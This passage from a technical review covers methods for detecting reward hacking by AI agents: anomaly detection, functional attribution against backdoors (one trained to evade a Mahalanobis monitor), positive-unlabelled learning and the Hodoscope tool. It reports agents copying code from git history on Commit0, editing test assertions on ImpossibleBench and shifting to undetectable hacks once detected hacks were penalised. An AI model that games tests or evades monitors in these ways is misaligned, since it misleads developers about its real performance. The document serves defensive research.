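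Some of this success could also have come from detectors simply noticing an unfamiliar name, because every honest example said Alice and every anomalous one said Bob. Johnston and colleagues therefore created 16 names for each role. Their clean set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other names from each role. With a Mahalanobis detector on the activations of Mistral 7B, this change made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition.

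They tried many combinations of features and scoring rules on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One rule, the local outlier factor, compares the density of the clean data around a new example with the density around its neighbours. Another counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on the new example but were never active on the clean set. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The table shows AUROC averaged over detectors for four of the datasets.

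| Task | Bob's faulty rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Expects the first digit to be one too high | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | Faulty arithmetic | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Whether a city has over 30,000 people | Checks whether the country is among the ten most populous | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Whether a review is positive | Looks for words on a list of positive words | 0.488 | 0.528 |

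Llama had learned to treat the two roles differently on the last two tasks, so a lack of anomalous behaviour can't explain the poor scores there. The city task had an unintended complication, though. Small cities counted as hard, so the correct answer was "yes" for the easy questions in the clean set and "no" for the hard ones in the test. Coding tasks could have a similar problem if a developer verifies mostly easy solutions and then monitors difficult work.

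Changing the scoring rule made little difference; the information in the features mattered more. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 when both used activations. The correlation was 0.60 when the second detector used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. Detection tended to work when a straight line could separate the two roles in the activations, and no detector did well when that separation was very small.

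The experiment also offers a limited test of the view that made-up examples are enough. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements had an average AUROC of 0.642 on Mistral, while the clean-only Mahalanobis detector on activations reached 0.816. Misconceptions may be a poor imitation of Bob's errors, so this result does not rule out that better made-up examples would be enough.

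### Attributing an output to trusted examples

Mahalanobis detectors check where an activation lies. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead test whether the mechanisms the model uses on trusted examples can account for a new output. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, a small change to the model's weights should help both or harm both.

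Their method makes many small changes to the weights while keeping the model close to its original state. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted example and on the new one. The loss is high when the altered model gives a low probability to the text that the original model wrote. If ℓ(*z*) is the list of losses for example *z*, the suspicion score of a new rollout *x*, compared with *n* trusted examples, is:

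*s*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ corr(ℓ(*z*ᵢ), ℓ(*x*))

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 after four changes. If a new rollout has losses of 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 0.997, which suggests a shared mechanism. A rollout with losses of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted example and looks anomalous.

The tests used backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. The simple trigger was a tag, and the complex one was a biography describing the user as a software engineer. For the obfuscated version, the team reused the tag but also trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table shows AUROC on Gemma 2 2B after the longest training in each setting. TED, one of the comparison methods, tracks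 how an example's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Complex | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method also reached 0.987 to 0.992 on the larger Llama 3.1 8B with the simple trigger. These numbers exclude cases where the backdoor failed to fire or fired without its trigger, so they measure detection of clear examples.

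Reward hacks may be harder to detect than backdoors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy mechanism must depend on directions in weight space that barely affect normal performance, since otherwise ordinary testing would expose it. A backdoor fits this description because it is separate from the normal behaviour and inactive most of the time. A hack learned during reinforcement learning may instead share much of its mechanism with ordinary coding. Honest agents also run `git log` and apply patches, so weight changes that affect these skills could affect both honest and hacking rollouts.

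The method also takes a lot of compute. It took about 26 seconds per example with Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 GPU. At that rate, 100,000 rollouts would need more than 700 GPU-hours, and an agent's rollout can be much longer than the chat responses in the test. The team suggests first running a detector that needs little compute, then applying functional attribution only to what it flags.

They also tested the effect of contaminating the clean set. On an image model with a backdoor, the AUROC of the average-correlation score fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the clean set contained the same trigger as the test images. The AUROC of a variant that compared images with each class separately fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Examples with a different trigger had almost no effect. If this carries over to coding, a few copied fixes in the clean set would mainly weaken the detection of copied fixes.

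### Density depends on the choice of features

One might hope that a better model of honest work would fix these failures. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a perfect density model can give the wrong ranking, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the data. If *z* = *f*(*x*) is a reversible change of a single feature, the density of the new feature is:

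*p*(*z*) = *p*(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

Stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density. With several features, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces *f*′.

For example, let *x* be the share of an agent's commands that run tests, and suppose its density among honest rollouts is 2*x* between 0 and 1. A rollout at 0.2 has density 0.4 and one at 0.9 has density 1.8, so the first looks more anomalous. The developer could record *x*⁴ or *x*² instead without losing any information. With *x*⁴, the densities become 12.5 and about 0.62, so the second rollout looks more anomalous. With *x*², both densities are 1, so neither looks more anomalous than the other.

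Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can happen with almost any data. For any positive density on a region without holes or dents, and almost any ranking, some reversible change of features produces that ranking. More data can't solve this, because the proof already assumes the density is known exactly. Rescaling or rotating the features doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, but replacing a file count by its logarithm can still change which rollout looks more unusual.

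The proof covers continuous features such as activations. It doesn't apply directly to the probability of a text because text is discrete, but choices such as how to split text into tokens can cause a similar problem, according to the paper.

### What clean data cannot determine

Changing the features isn't the only difficulty. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when any algorithm could learn to detect an unknown class from examples of the known one. Applied to reward hacking, a detector's error is:

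error = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × (1 − recall)

π is the class prior, the share of hacks among the rollouts. Detection is learnable if, as the clean set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error among the available detectors. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of honest work and hacks that the developer considers possible.

If the developer rules nothing out, this is impossible for any set of detectors that contains at least two different rules. The difficulty comes from overlap between hacks and honest work. Suppose all hacks and 10% of honest rollouts search the commit history early, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. If a fraction π of rollouts are hacks, flagging this pattern gives an error of 0.1(1 − π), while ignoring it gives an error of π. Flagging is better only if hacks make up more than one rollout in eleven, and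 a clean set contains no information about how common hacks are.

AUROC doesn't depend on π, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. A ranking that is best for one kind of hack may not be best for another, and the clean data are the same in both cases.

The problem remains even if hacks never look exactly like honest work. A finite clean set leaves gaps, and each gap could contain hacks or honest rollouts that the developer hasn't sampled. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still impossible in this case for many sets of detectors with limited capacity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to detectors of any complexity, even if the number of clean examples needed can vary from case to case.

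They also showed that detection is learnable under a stronger assumption, that every hack is more than some known distance τ from every possible honest rollout. The developer can then accept any rollout within τ of a clean example and flag the rest. This rule never misses a hack, and its false-positive rate falls towards zero as the clean set grows. If honest work also fits within a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many clean examples are enough. Detection is also learnable if hacks and honest rollouts don't overlap and the density of either class changes smoothly.

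The rule can require a very large clean set if there are many features. If honest work spans a range of 10τ along each feature, it fills 10 cells of width τ with one feature, 100 with two and a billion with nine. Real data usually occupy only a small part of such a space, but this growth is why a few informative features can be better than thousands of raw activations.

### Restoring the signal with better features

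Defenders of clean-only detection can accept all these results, because the theorems rule out a detector that works for every possible kind of hack. Reward hacks are a narrower class, and a developer can choose features that are likely to place them far from honest work. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the internal representations of a suitably trained network often separate the two this way, which may explain why practical detectors do better than the theory suggests.

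In the earlier example, the hack scored 3.33 and the honest hard task 3.16. Suppose the developer adds a third feature, the share of submitted lines that had already appeared in the output of a command, and that it is uncorrelated with the other two. If the hack is 5 standard deviations above the mean on this feature and the hard task is at the mean, the hack's score rises to √(11.1 + 25) = 6.0, while the hard task's stays at 3.16. A threshold of 4 now separates them.

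Irrelevant features, by contrast, make the hack harder to detect. If the developer adds 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features unrelated to hacking, each rollout's squared distance rises by about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The hack adds only 26 to the squared distance, so random variation can easily hide it.

The quirky-model experiments are consistent with this. Mallen and colleagues reduced each layer to one number related to whether the answer was correct, and got an average AUROC of about 0.94. Johnston and colleagues used raw activations and the Mahalanobis distance, and got 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. But Johnston and colleagues also removed the clue from the names and used different models, so it isn't certain that the choice of features explains the whole gap.

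Choosing features also requires some of the knowledge about hacks that this view was supposed to do without. A developer would measure overlap with command output only after thinking of copied answers, and that feature would not detect a program that exits early with a success status. A more general feature, such as an internal sign that the model represents its own solution as incomplete, could detect more hacks, but the developer can't confirm from honest examples that unknown hacks will affect it. The features must also remain informative as the policy's honest work changes during training.

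Le Lan and Dinh recommend making such assumptions explicit by comparing two densities:

ratio = *p*_honest(*x*) / *p*_background(*x*)

A low ratio means the rollout is more typical of the background than of honest work. Any reversible change of features multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the example with the share of test commands, a uniform background gives a ratio of 2*x* whether the developer records *x*, *x*² or *x*⁴.

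The developer still has to choose the background, which means guessing what anomalies look like. Some methods in the survey by Lu and colleagues generate artificial outliers from the sparse edges of the normal data, which assumes that real anomalies will appear there too. The developer can instead use the policy's own unlabelled rollouts as the background, since they contain any hacks the policy has found.

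## The view that unlabelled rollouts supply what is missing

During training, the policy generates a large pool of unlabelled rollouts, which contains the information about hacks that a clean set lacks. Because a successful hack earns reward, training makes the policy repeat it, so by the time the policy uses a novel hack regularly, the pool probably contains many examples of it. The developer only has to find what the pool contains that honest work does not, without imagining the hack or prompting a model to perform it.

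A pool can expose even hacks that look normal individually, if they make one kind of rollout unusually common. In the earlier Gaussian example, one hack matched average honest work on both features. Suppose 1% of honest rollouts fall in a small region around that average, and 5% of the pool are hacks that all fall there too. The region then holds 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95% of the pool, about six times its share of the clean set.

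Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is learning from labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. The labelled class is usually the positive one. Here hacks are the positive class, so a developer with a set of clean rollouts has the reverse case, in which only negatives are labelled.

Data of this kind already exist. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, covers 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. It includes 1,014 agent rollouts that reviewers confirmed as benign and 8,229 presumed benign without review. METR expects about 6% of the presumed labels to be wrong, which would mean roughly 490 rollouts contain some unwanted behaviour, though not necessarily a reward hack.

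### Ranking rollouts without knowing how many are hacks

Suppose a developer sorts rollouts into three behaviours, all of which honest agents show: making only ordinary edits, editing a test, and reading the repository's history.

| Behaviour | Share of clean set | Share of pool | Pool ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | 0.92 | 0.874 | 0.95 |
| Test edits | 0.07 | 0.0765 | 1.09 |
| History reading | 0.01 | 0.0495 | 4.95 |

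History reading is almost five times as common in the pool as in the clean set, which makes it the obvious suspect. The reasoning behind this starts from the fact that the pool is a mixture of honest work and hacks:

*p*_pool(*x*) = (1 − π) *p*_honest(*x*) + π *p*_hack(*x*)

Dividing both sides by the honest density gives:

*p*_pool(*x*) / *p*_honest(*x*) = (1 − π) + π × *p*_hack(*x*) / *p*_honest(*x*)

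The ratio of hack density to honest density is the best possible score for separating hacks from honest rollouts, but the developer can't compute it without examples of hacks. The developer can estimate the ratio of pool density to honest density using only the clean set and the pool. If π, the fraction of hacks in the pool, is above zero, the two ratios rise and fall together, so they rank rollouts the same way.

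Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, used this fact to turn the problem into ordinary classification. The developer trains a classifier to tell clean rollouts from pool rollouts, then sets the threshold using clean rollouts kept out of training. Most pool rollouts are honest, but they resemble the clean set, so they don't change how the classifier ranks rollouts. In the example, flagging only history reading gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and flagging test edits as well gives 8%. The developer needs to know only that π isn't zero.

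Blanchard and colleagues also explain that a detector trained only on clean data assumes hacks are spread evenly over the region that honest work occupies. Under that assumption, flagging the rollouts with the lowest honest density is the best strategy. With a pool of unlabelled rollouts, the developer can replace the assumption with the hacks' actual distribution.

This is harder when hacks are rare. Suppose a classifier separates the clean set from the pool slightly less well than the best classifier with the same false-positive rate. If a fraction π of the pool are hacks, its shortfall in recall on hacks can be 1/π times its shortfall on the clean-against-pool task. When π is 5%, a shortfall of 0.01 on that task can mean missing another 20% of hacks. When π is 1%, the bound doesn't rule out missing every hack with the same shortfall.

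Early in training, the pool may contain no hacks at all. The clean set and the pool then have the same distribution, and a classifier trained to separate them does no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a few artificial examples to the pool, with features drawn uniformly at random. If the pool contains no real hacks, the classifier learns to pick out the artificial examples and works like an ordinary anomaly detector. Any real hacks in the pool outnumber the artificial examples and determine what the classifier learns.

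### Measuring errors when one class has no labels

A ranking doesn't show how many hacks a detector misses. To estimate that, or to train a detector to make as few errors as possible, the developer needs the detector's risk, which is its average loss over all rollouts. The loss on a rollout grows as the detector's score moves away from the correct answer.

Let R_p⁺ be the average loss on hacks when the correct answer is "hack", and R_n⁻ the average loss on honest rollouts when the correct answer is "honest". The risk is:

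R = πR_p⁺ + (1 − π)R_n⁻

Now suppose the developer has some labelled hacks and a pool, but no clean set. The first term is easy to estimate and the second is not. The developer can, however, pretend that every rollout in the pool is honest and compute the average loss, R_u⁻. Since the pool is a mixture, this loss has two parts:

R_u⁻ = πR_p⁻ + (1 − π)R_n⁻

Here R_p⁻ is the average loss on hacks when one pretends that they are honest, which the developer can estimate from the labelled hacks. Subtracting that part leaves the missing term:

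(1 − π)R_n⁻ = R_u⁻ − πR_p⁻

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, build on this identity. A developer with a clean set and no labelled hacks can swap the classes. Pretending that every rollout in the pool is a hack and subtracting the honest part gives:

πR_p⁺ = R_u⁺ − (1 − π)R_n⁺

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and consider the rule that flags only history reading. If every rollout is counted as a hack, the rule misses 95.05% of the pool and 99% of the clean set. With π at 5%, the missed hacks make up 0.9505 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.01 of the pool. That is a fifth of the hacks, so recall is 80%. The developer can estimate recall this way without any labelled hacks, but the estimate depends on knowing π.

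The estimate is also less precise than the size of the pool suggests. Ignoring constants, the error in πR_p⁺ shrinks like π/√*n*_hacks with labelled hacks, and like (1 − π)/√*n*_clean + 1/√*n*_pool with a clean set and a pool. If π = 5%, a clean set of 10,000 and a pool of a million give about the same precision as a representative sample of 23 labelled hacks, but for a novel hack the developer has none.

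### Correcting a loss that falls below zero

The subtraction in this formula lets a large neural network reach a negative estimated loss, which is impossible for a real loss, by memorising the clean set and flagging everything else. Such a network makes no errors on the clean rollouts. It flags every pool rollout, which would be correct if they were all hacks, so R_u⁺ is 0. It flags none of the clean rollouts, which would all be misses if they were hacks, so R_n⁺ is 1. With π at 5%, the estimated loss on hacks is 0 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.95. Training on this estimate would favour the memorising network over a useful one.

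Kiryo and colleagues correct this by replacing a negative estimate with zero. With a clean set, the corrected risk is:

R = (1 − π)R_n⁻ + max{0, R_u⁺ − (1 − π)R_n⁺}

Their training algorithm checks the estimate on each small batch of data. When the estimate falls too far below zero, the algorithm steps in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorisation.

They tested the correction on telling even handwritten digits from odd ones, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The network trained with the correction did better on new digits than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled examples. The network trained without it did worse than either, and its training risk fell below zero. About half the digits were even, but hacks may be a small part of a pool of rollouts. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the correction to classes of unequal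 size and to positives that are hard to separate from negatives.

### Why known hacks are a poor guide to novel ones

Most developers have already caught some hacks, so it is tempting to use them as the labelled class. But the formula then replaces an average over all hacks with an average over the known ones. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field, call the assumption that justifies this "selected completely at random", or SCAR. Every hack must have the same chance *c* of receiving a label, whatever its features:

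P(labelled | *x*, hack) = *c*

A novel hack violates SCAR by definition, because its chance of receiving a label is zero.

Suppose that 5% of the rollouts in the pool are hacks, and that 20% of those hacks edit tests while the other 80% copy a fix from the history. The developer knows the overall share of hacks, π, but has labelled only test edits. The formula then treats all hacks as test edits and everything else as honest work.

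| Behaviour | Actual chance of a hack | Chance inferred from labelled test edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | 0% | 0% |
| Test edits | 13% | 65% |
| History reading | 81% | 0% |

The detector wrongly learns that reading history is always honest and that most test edits are hacks. A larger pool of unlabelled rollouts would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, under which a rollout's chance of being labelled depends on its features. If the developer knows those chances, they can correct for uneven labelling by dividing each labelled hack's weight by its chance, so a hack with half the usual chance of a label counts twice as much. This can't help with a novel hack, because its chance of a label is zero and the developer can't divide by zero.

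Penalising known hacks during training can make the mismatch worse. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studied settings where a detector could find some hacks but not others. Under ordinary training, the policies learned to hack at a high rate, using either detectable hacks alone or a mix of both types. Penalising the detected hacks led the policies to settle on undetectable ones instead. Labelled hacks from early in such a run would be little help in detecting the hacks in the later pool.

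The version with a clean set avoids this problem because it uses no labelled hacks. It instead requires SCAR to hold for honest work, so the clean set must be a fair sample of all the honest rollouts in the pool. This condition is also easy to violate. Suppose the pool contains no hacks, and 90% of its rollouts make ordinary edits, 7% edit tests and 3% read history. Suppose also that the clean set has the shares in the earlier table, with only 1% reading history, because reviewers verified mostly easy tasks. The comparison would then wrongly suggest that at least 2.2% of the pool are hacks and that 93% of those hacks read history.

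A developer can reduce this error by drawing the clean set from the same tasks and training stage as the pool. Removing the verified rollouts from the pool creates a smaller problem, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call internal label shift in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*. If 500 of 10,000 rollouts are hacks and the developer moves 4,000 honest ones into the clean set, the share of hacks in the pool rises from 5% to 8.3%. Formulas that assume nothing was removed from the pool then give biased results.

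### The share of hacks that fits the data

The estimate of recall depended on knowing π, but the clean set and the pool do not determine it. For any proposed value, the developer can solve the mixture equation for the hacks:

*p*_hack(*x*) = [*p*_pool(*x*) − (1 − π) *p*_honest(*x*)] / π

| Behaviour | Clean set | Pool | Hacks if π = 5% | Hacks if π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | 0.92 | 0.874 | 0 | 0.46 |
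| Test edits | 0.07 | 0.0765 | 0.2 | 0.135 |
| History reading | 0.01 | 0.0495 | 0.8 | 0.405 |

Both solutions fit exactly. If π is 5%, the share of the pool that makes ordinary edits is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.874. If π is 10%, the share is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.46 = 0.874. The other two rows work the same way. Collecting more rollouts wouldn't show which solution is right, because the calculation already uses exact shares.

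Under the solution with a 5% hack rate, no rollout with an ordinary edit is a hack. Under the 10% solution, 0.10 × 0.46 / 0.874 = 5.3% of rollouts with an ordinary edit are hacks. In a pool of 100,000 rollouts, that would be 4,600 hacks among the 87,400 rollouts that look least suspicious.

The 10% solution is an even mix of the 5% solution and the clean distribution, so half of its hacks look just like honest work. This is plausible because a fix remembered from training data, which Ludwig and colleagues count as an exploit, would be an ordinary edit in these three categories.

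Five per cent is only the minimum share of hacks in the pool. At 4%, the fraction of hacks that make ordinary edits would have to be (0.874 − 0.96 × 0.92) / 0.04 = −0.23, which is impossible. Every share from 5% to 100% fits. Jain, White and colleagues (2016) prove in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that, in general, the largest possible share of the known class is the smallest ratio of pool density to known-class density, and that every smaller share also fits. In the example, the smallest ratio is 0.874/0.92 = 0.95, so honest work can make up at most 95% of the pool.

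### Assumptions that determine the share

A developer has to add an assumption to choose one value from this range. Irreducibility is the assumption that the distribution of hacks contains no portion of the honest distribution. The 10% solution violates it because half of its hack distribution is a copy of the honest distribution. Every other value above the 5% minimum also violates it, so 5% is the only answer.

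A stronger assumption uses an anchor set, here a region containing only honest work. If the developer knows that ordinary edits are never hacks, their share of the pool must be (1 − π) times their share of the clean set, so the ratio of 0.95 gives π = 0.05. Bekker and Davis rank assumptions of this type from strongest to weakest as non-overlapping classes, anchor sets and irreducibility. With a finite list of behaviours, irreducibility also requires at least one behaviour to be free of hacks, but the developer doesn't need to know which.

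The developer can't check either assumption from the clean set and the pool, since solutions that violate it fit the data equally well. But the developer can describe the rollouts in more detail. Suppose the true share of hacks is 10%, and none of the hacks hidden among ordinary edits include reasoning about the cause of the bug. In the clean set, 90% of all rollouts make ordinary edits with such reasoning and 2% make them without it. In the pool, the shares are 81% and 6.4%. The smallest ratio of pool share to clean share is now 0.81/0.90 = 0.90, so the minimum share of hacks rises to the true value of 10%. More detail can never lower the exact minimum, but it leaves fewer rollouts in each category, which makes the estimated ratios noisier.

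### Estimating the minimum from real data

Any detector provides a lower bound on π, according to a result by Blanchard and colleagues:

π ≥ 1 − (share of pool not flagged) / (share of clean set not flagged)

Flagging only history reading gives a bound of 1 − 0.9505/0.99 = 4.0%. Flagging test edits as well gives 1 − 0.874/0.92 = 5%, the exact minimum. With limited data, the developer must allow for sampling error in both shares. If each set has 10,000 rollouts and the developer chose the second rule beforehand, a margin of about 1.4 percentage points on each share lowers the bound to 2.1%, with roughly 90% confidence. If the clean set is a fair sample, a bound above zero is evidence that the pool contains something other than honest work.

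Blanchard and colleagues prove that, when the features are continuous, no useful upper bound can hold for every possible kind of hack, even under irreducibility, because hacks can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from honest work. The proof does not cover a finite list of behaviours like the one in the example. For richer descriptions such as activations, a developer can find good evidence that a pool contains hacks but can't show, without further assumptions, that it contains none.

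The estimation method can add its own error. One simple approach scales the clean distribution by a factor θ and takes the θ that brings it closest to the pool as the honest share. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show that with common measures of closeness this overestimates the share of the labelled class whenever the classes overlap. Here the labelled class is the clean set, so the method underestimates the share of hacks. For the three behaviours, one such measure, the Pearson divergence, gives θ = 0.967, so π appears to be 3.3%.

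That answer is impossible, because 0.967 × 0.92 = 0.889 is more than the pool's share of ordinary edits. The correction by du Plessis and colleagues rules out any θ for which the scaled distribution exceeds the pool anywhere. This limits θ to at most 0.95 and brings π back to 5%. That 5% is still the minimum, and it equals the true share only if some region is free of hacks.

### When the clean set also contains hacks

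Suppose 2% of the clean set are hacks that reviewers missed, with the same distribution as in the 5% solution. The clean set's share of ordinary edits falls to 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.9016, and the smallest ratio rises to 0.874/0.9016 = 0.969, so the estimated minimum drops from 5% to 3.1%. If the clean set contained the same proportion of hacks as the pool, the two would have the same distribution, and comparing them would reveal no hacks.

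*Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) shows how to recover both shares when the labelled set contains errors. The method requires mutual irreducibility, meaning that neither class contains a portion of the other's distribution. The example fails this condition because honest work includes some test edits and some history reading, the two behaviours that make up the hacks. The formulas therefore attribute all history reading to hacks, and they overestimate the share of hacks as 6.2% in the pool and 3.2% in the clean set, when the true shares are 5% and 2%.

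### Choosing a threshold that guarantees recall

A developer may want a threshold that catches, say, 95% of hacks, whatever they look like. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to set such a threshold for any new category, given a clean set, a pool and the value of π.

The developer fits an anomaly detector to the clean set and scores both sets. Let *F*(*s*) be the share of rollouts that score at or below *s*. The mixture equation also holds for these shares, so the developer can work out the share of hacks below any threshold:

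*F*_hack(*s*) = [*F*_pool(*s*) − (1 − π) *F*_honest(*s*)] / π

The method chooses the highest threshold at which this share is no more than 5%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the anomaly detector, but a poor detector produces more false positives.

Suppose the detector scores history reading highest, then test edits, then ordinary edits. With π set to 5%, flagging only history reading would miss 20% of hacks. Flagging test edits as well would miss none and wrongly flag 8% of honest work, so the method sets the threshold there. But if the true share is 10%, that threshold catches only 0.135 + 0.405 = 54% of hacks. If the developer had entered 10%, catching 95% of hacks would require flagging ordinary edits too, and therefore every rollout.

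Liu and colleagues prove that overestimating π, the share of the new category, preserves the guarantee under a mild condition on the anomaly scores. In tests on six standard datasets, however, overestimating it by at most one percentage point raised the false-positive rate by 1 to 33.6 points, while recall rose by 1 to 5 points. The method therefore needs an upper bound on π that is close to the true value, but comparing the pool with the clean set gives a lower bound. Liu and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge or inspecting a sample of the data, though inspection works only if the reviewers can recognise the hack.

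The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Under the theorem, staying within five percentage points of the chosen recall with 95% confidence takes about 1.3 million rollouts in each set when π is 5% and about 35 million when π is 1%. These requirements are pessimistic. On synthetic data with 10,000 examples in each set and a target of 98%, average recall was 96.5% when the new category made up 5% of the pool and 93.2% when it made up 1%. With only 100 examples in each set, average recall in the 1% case fell to 71%. The theorem also assumes that future hacks come from the same distribution as those in the pool, which may not hold while the policy is still learning.

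### Whether anyone has tried this on reward hacks

No published work appears to apply PU learning directly to reward hacks. In the nearest application, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks a safety monitor's alarms so that reviewers can find the false ones. The case for using PU learning on reward hacks therefore rests on theorems and on experiments with other data.

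Other work on reward hacking has used pools of rollouts without PU learning. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language-model agents read training rollouts and their scores to look for hacks. When language models compared groups of rollouts on the TRACE benchmark, Deshpande and colleagues found that the ratio of honest to hacked rollouts in a group substantially changed detection.

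A developer who wanted to try PU learning would also have to choose and tune an algorithm. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, no algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple methods did well. Many published methods had been tuned on validation data with labels for both classes, which a developer facing a novel hack doesn't have.

Wang and colleagues recommend measures that need no such labels. One of them, adapted to a clean set, is the AUROC for telling pool rollouts from clean ones. A pool rollout is honest with probability 1 − π, in which case the detector can only guess, so this measure equals:

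(1 − π)/2 + π × AUROC

This measure rises whenever the true AUROC rises, so a developer can use it to tell which of two detectors is better without knowing π. But when π is 5%, an improvement in true AUROC from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the measure only from 0.51 to 0.52, so the developer needs many rollouts to detect the difference.

The measure also can't show how good the better detector is. Ranking history reading above test edits and test edits above ordinary edits scores 0.524 on the measure for the three-behaviour data, but the AUROC of that ranking is 0.987 if π is 5% and 0.744 if π is 10%.

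## The view that general signs of cheating need no training examples

A developer may be able to look for properties that hacks tend to share, even without realistic made-up hacks, a trustworthy clean set or enough rollouts to compare distributions. A hack depends on a flaw in a particular environment, so it should appear more in some models or tasks than in others. It usually takes less effort than the task, since otherwise training would be unlikely to favour it. It should also look unusual compared with honest attempts at similar tasks. A person or a language model can look for these signs without any labelled hacks, and the signs still apply when a policy finds a new trick.

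### Behaviour that is typical of one group

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, compares groups of rollouts, such as several models on one benchmark or one model on two versions of a task. It finds the actions most distinctive of one group, and a human reviewer then decides whether any of them are hacks.

The tool first splits each rollout into single actions, mostly tool calls. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, giving what the agent did and the likely reason, and leaves out file and library names. A command that prints twenty lines of a Django file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by "For inspecting surrounding logic". The same step in another project should get almost the same summary, so actions group by purpose instead of by project.

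An embedding model then turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, with similar summaries close together, and an algorithm called t-SNE reduces these to a point on a flat map. Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. If *f*_g(*p*) is the density of group *g* at point *p*, and there are *K* groups, the density difference is:

Δ_g(*p*) = *f*_g(*p*) − [1/(*K* − 1)] × (sum of the other groups' densities at *p*)

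Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 in the part of the map where agents read commit history. The first model's density exceeds the average of the other two by 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and the map shows that region in red.

The reviewer can click on points in the red regions or follow a ranked list. The list begins with the action that has the largest density difference. Each later place goes to the action with the highest score:

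score = weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list

An action's weight rises with the density difference, and its score is this weight multiplied by its distance from a listed action. An action with a weight of 0.9 at a distance of 0.2 scores 0.18, while one with a weight of 0.5 at a distance of 1 scores 0.5 and is listed first. The list therefore shows different distinctive behaviours rather than repeating one.

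### A new flaw and two known ones

Commit0 is a benchmark that strips most of the code from a repository and asks an agent to rewrite it. When Zhong and colleagues compared the available models on it, a cluster of git commands stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The agent had found the original code in the git history and copied it. This flaw in the benchmark was previously unknown. OpenHands, which includes Commit0 in its index of coding agents, has credited the Hodoscope team for its analysis.

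After the maintainers removed the history and tested the models again, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which suggests it had been fast because it was copying. Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the test probably had 16 repositories, and each of these four models would have lost two. Chance variation between runs could explain part of these smaller drops. MiniMax-M2.5's larger drop, together with a record of the copying, is much stronger evidence of cheating.

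The researchers also rediscovered two known problems. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by hacking. When they compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original versions, they found separate clusters for editing test assertions, adding special cases and keeping hidden state to satisfy the tests. On SWE-bench, they compared the model iQuest-Coder with four others and found a cluster of `git log` commands, although these made up only 79 of its 4,006 actions. Each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes of reading and at most 12 actions.

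To measure the saving in effort, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed hack. The table shows averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the data.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without the summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
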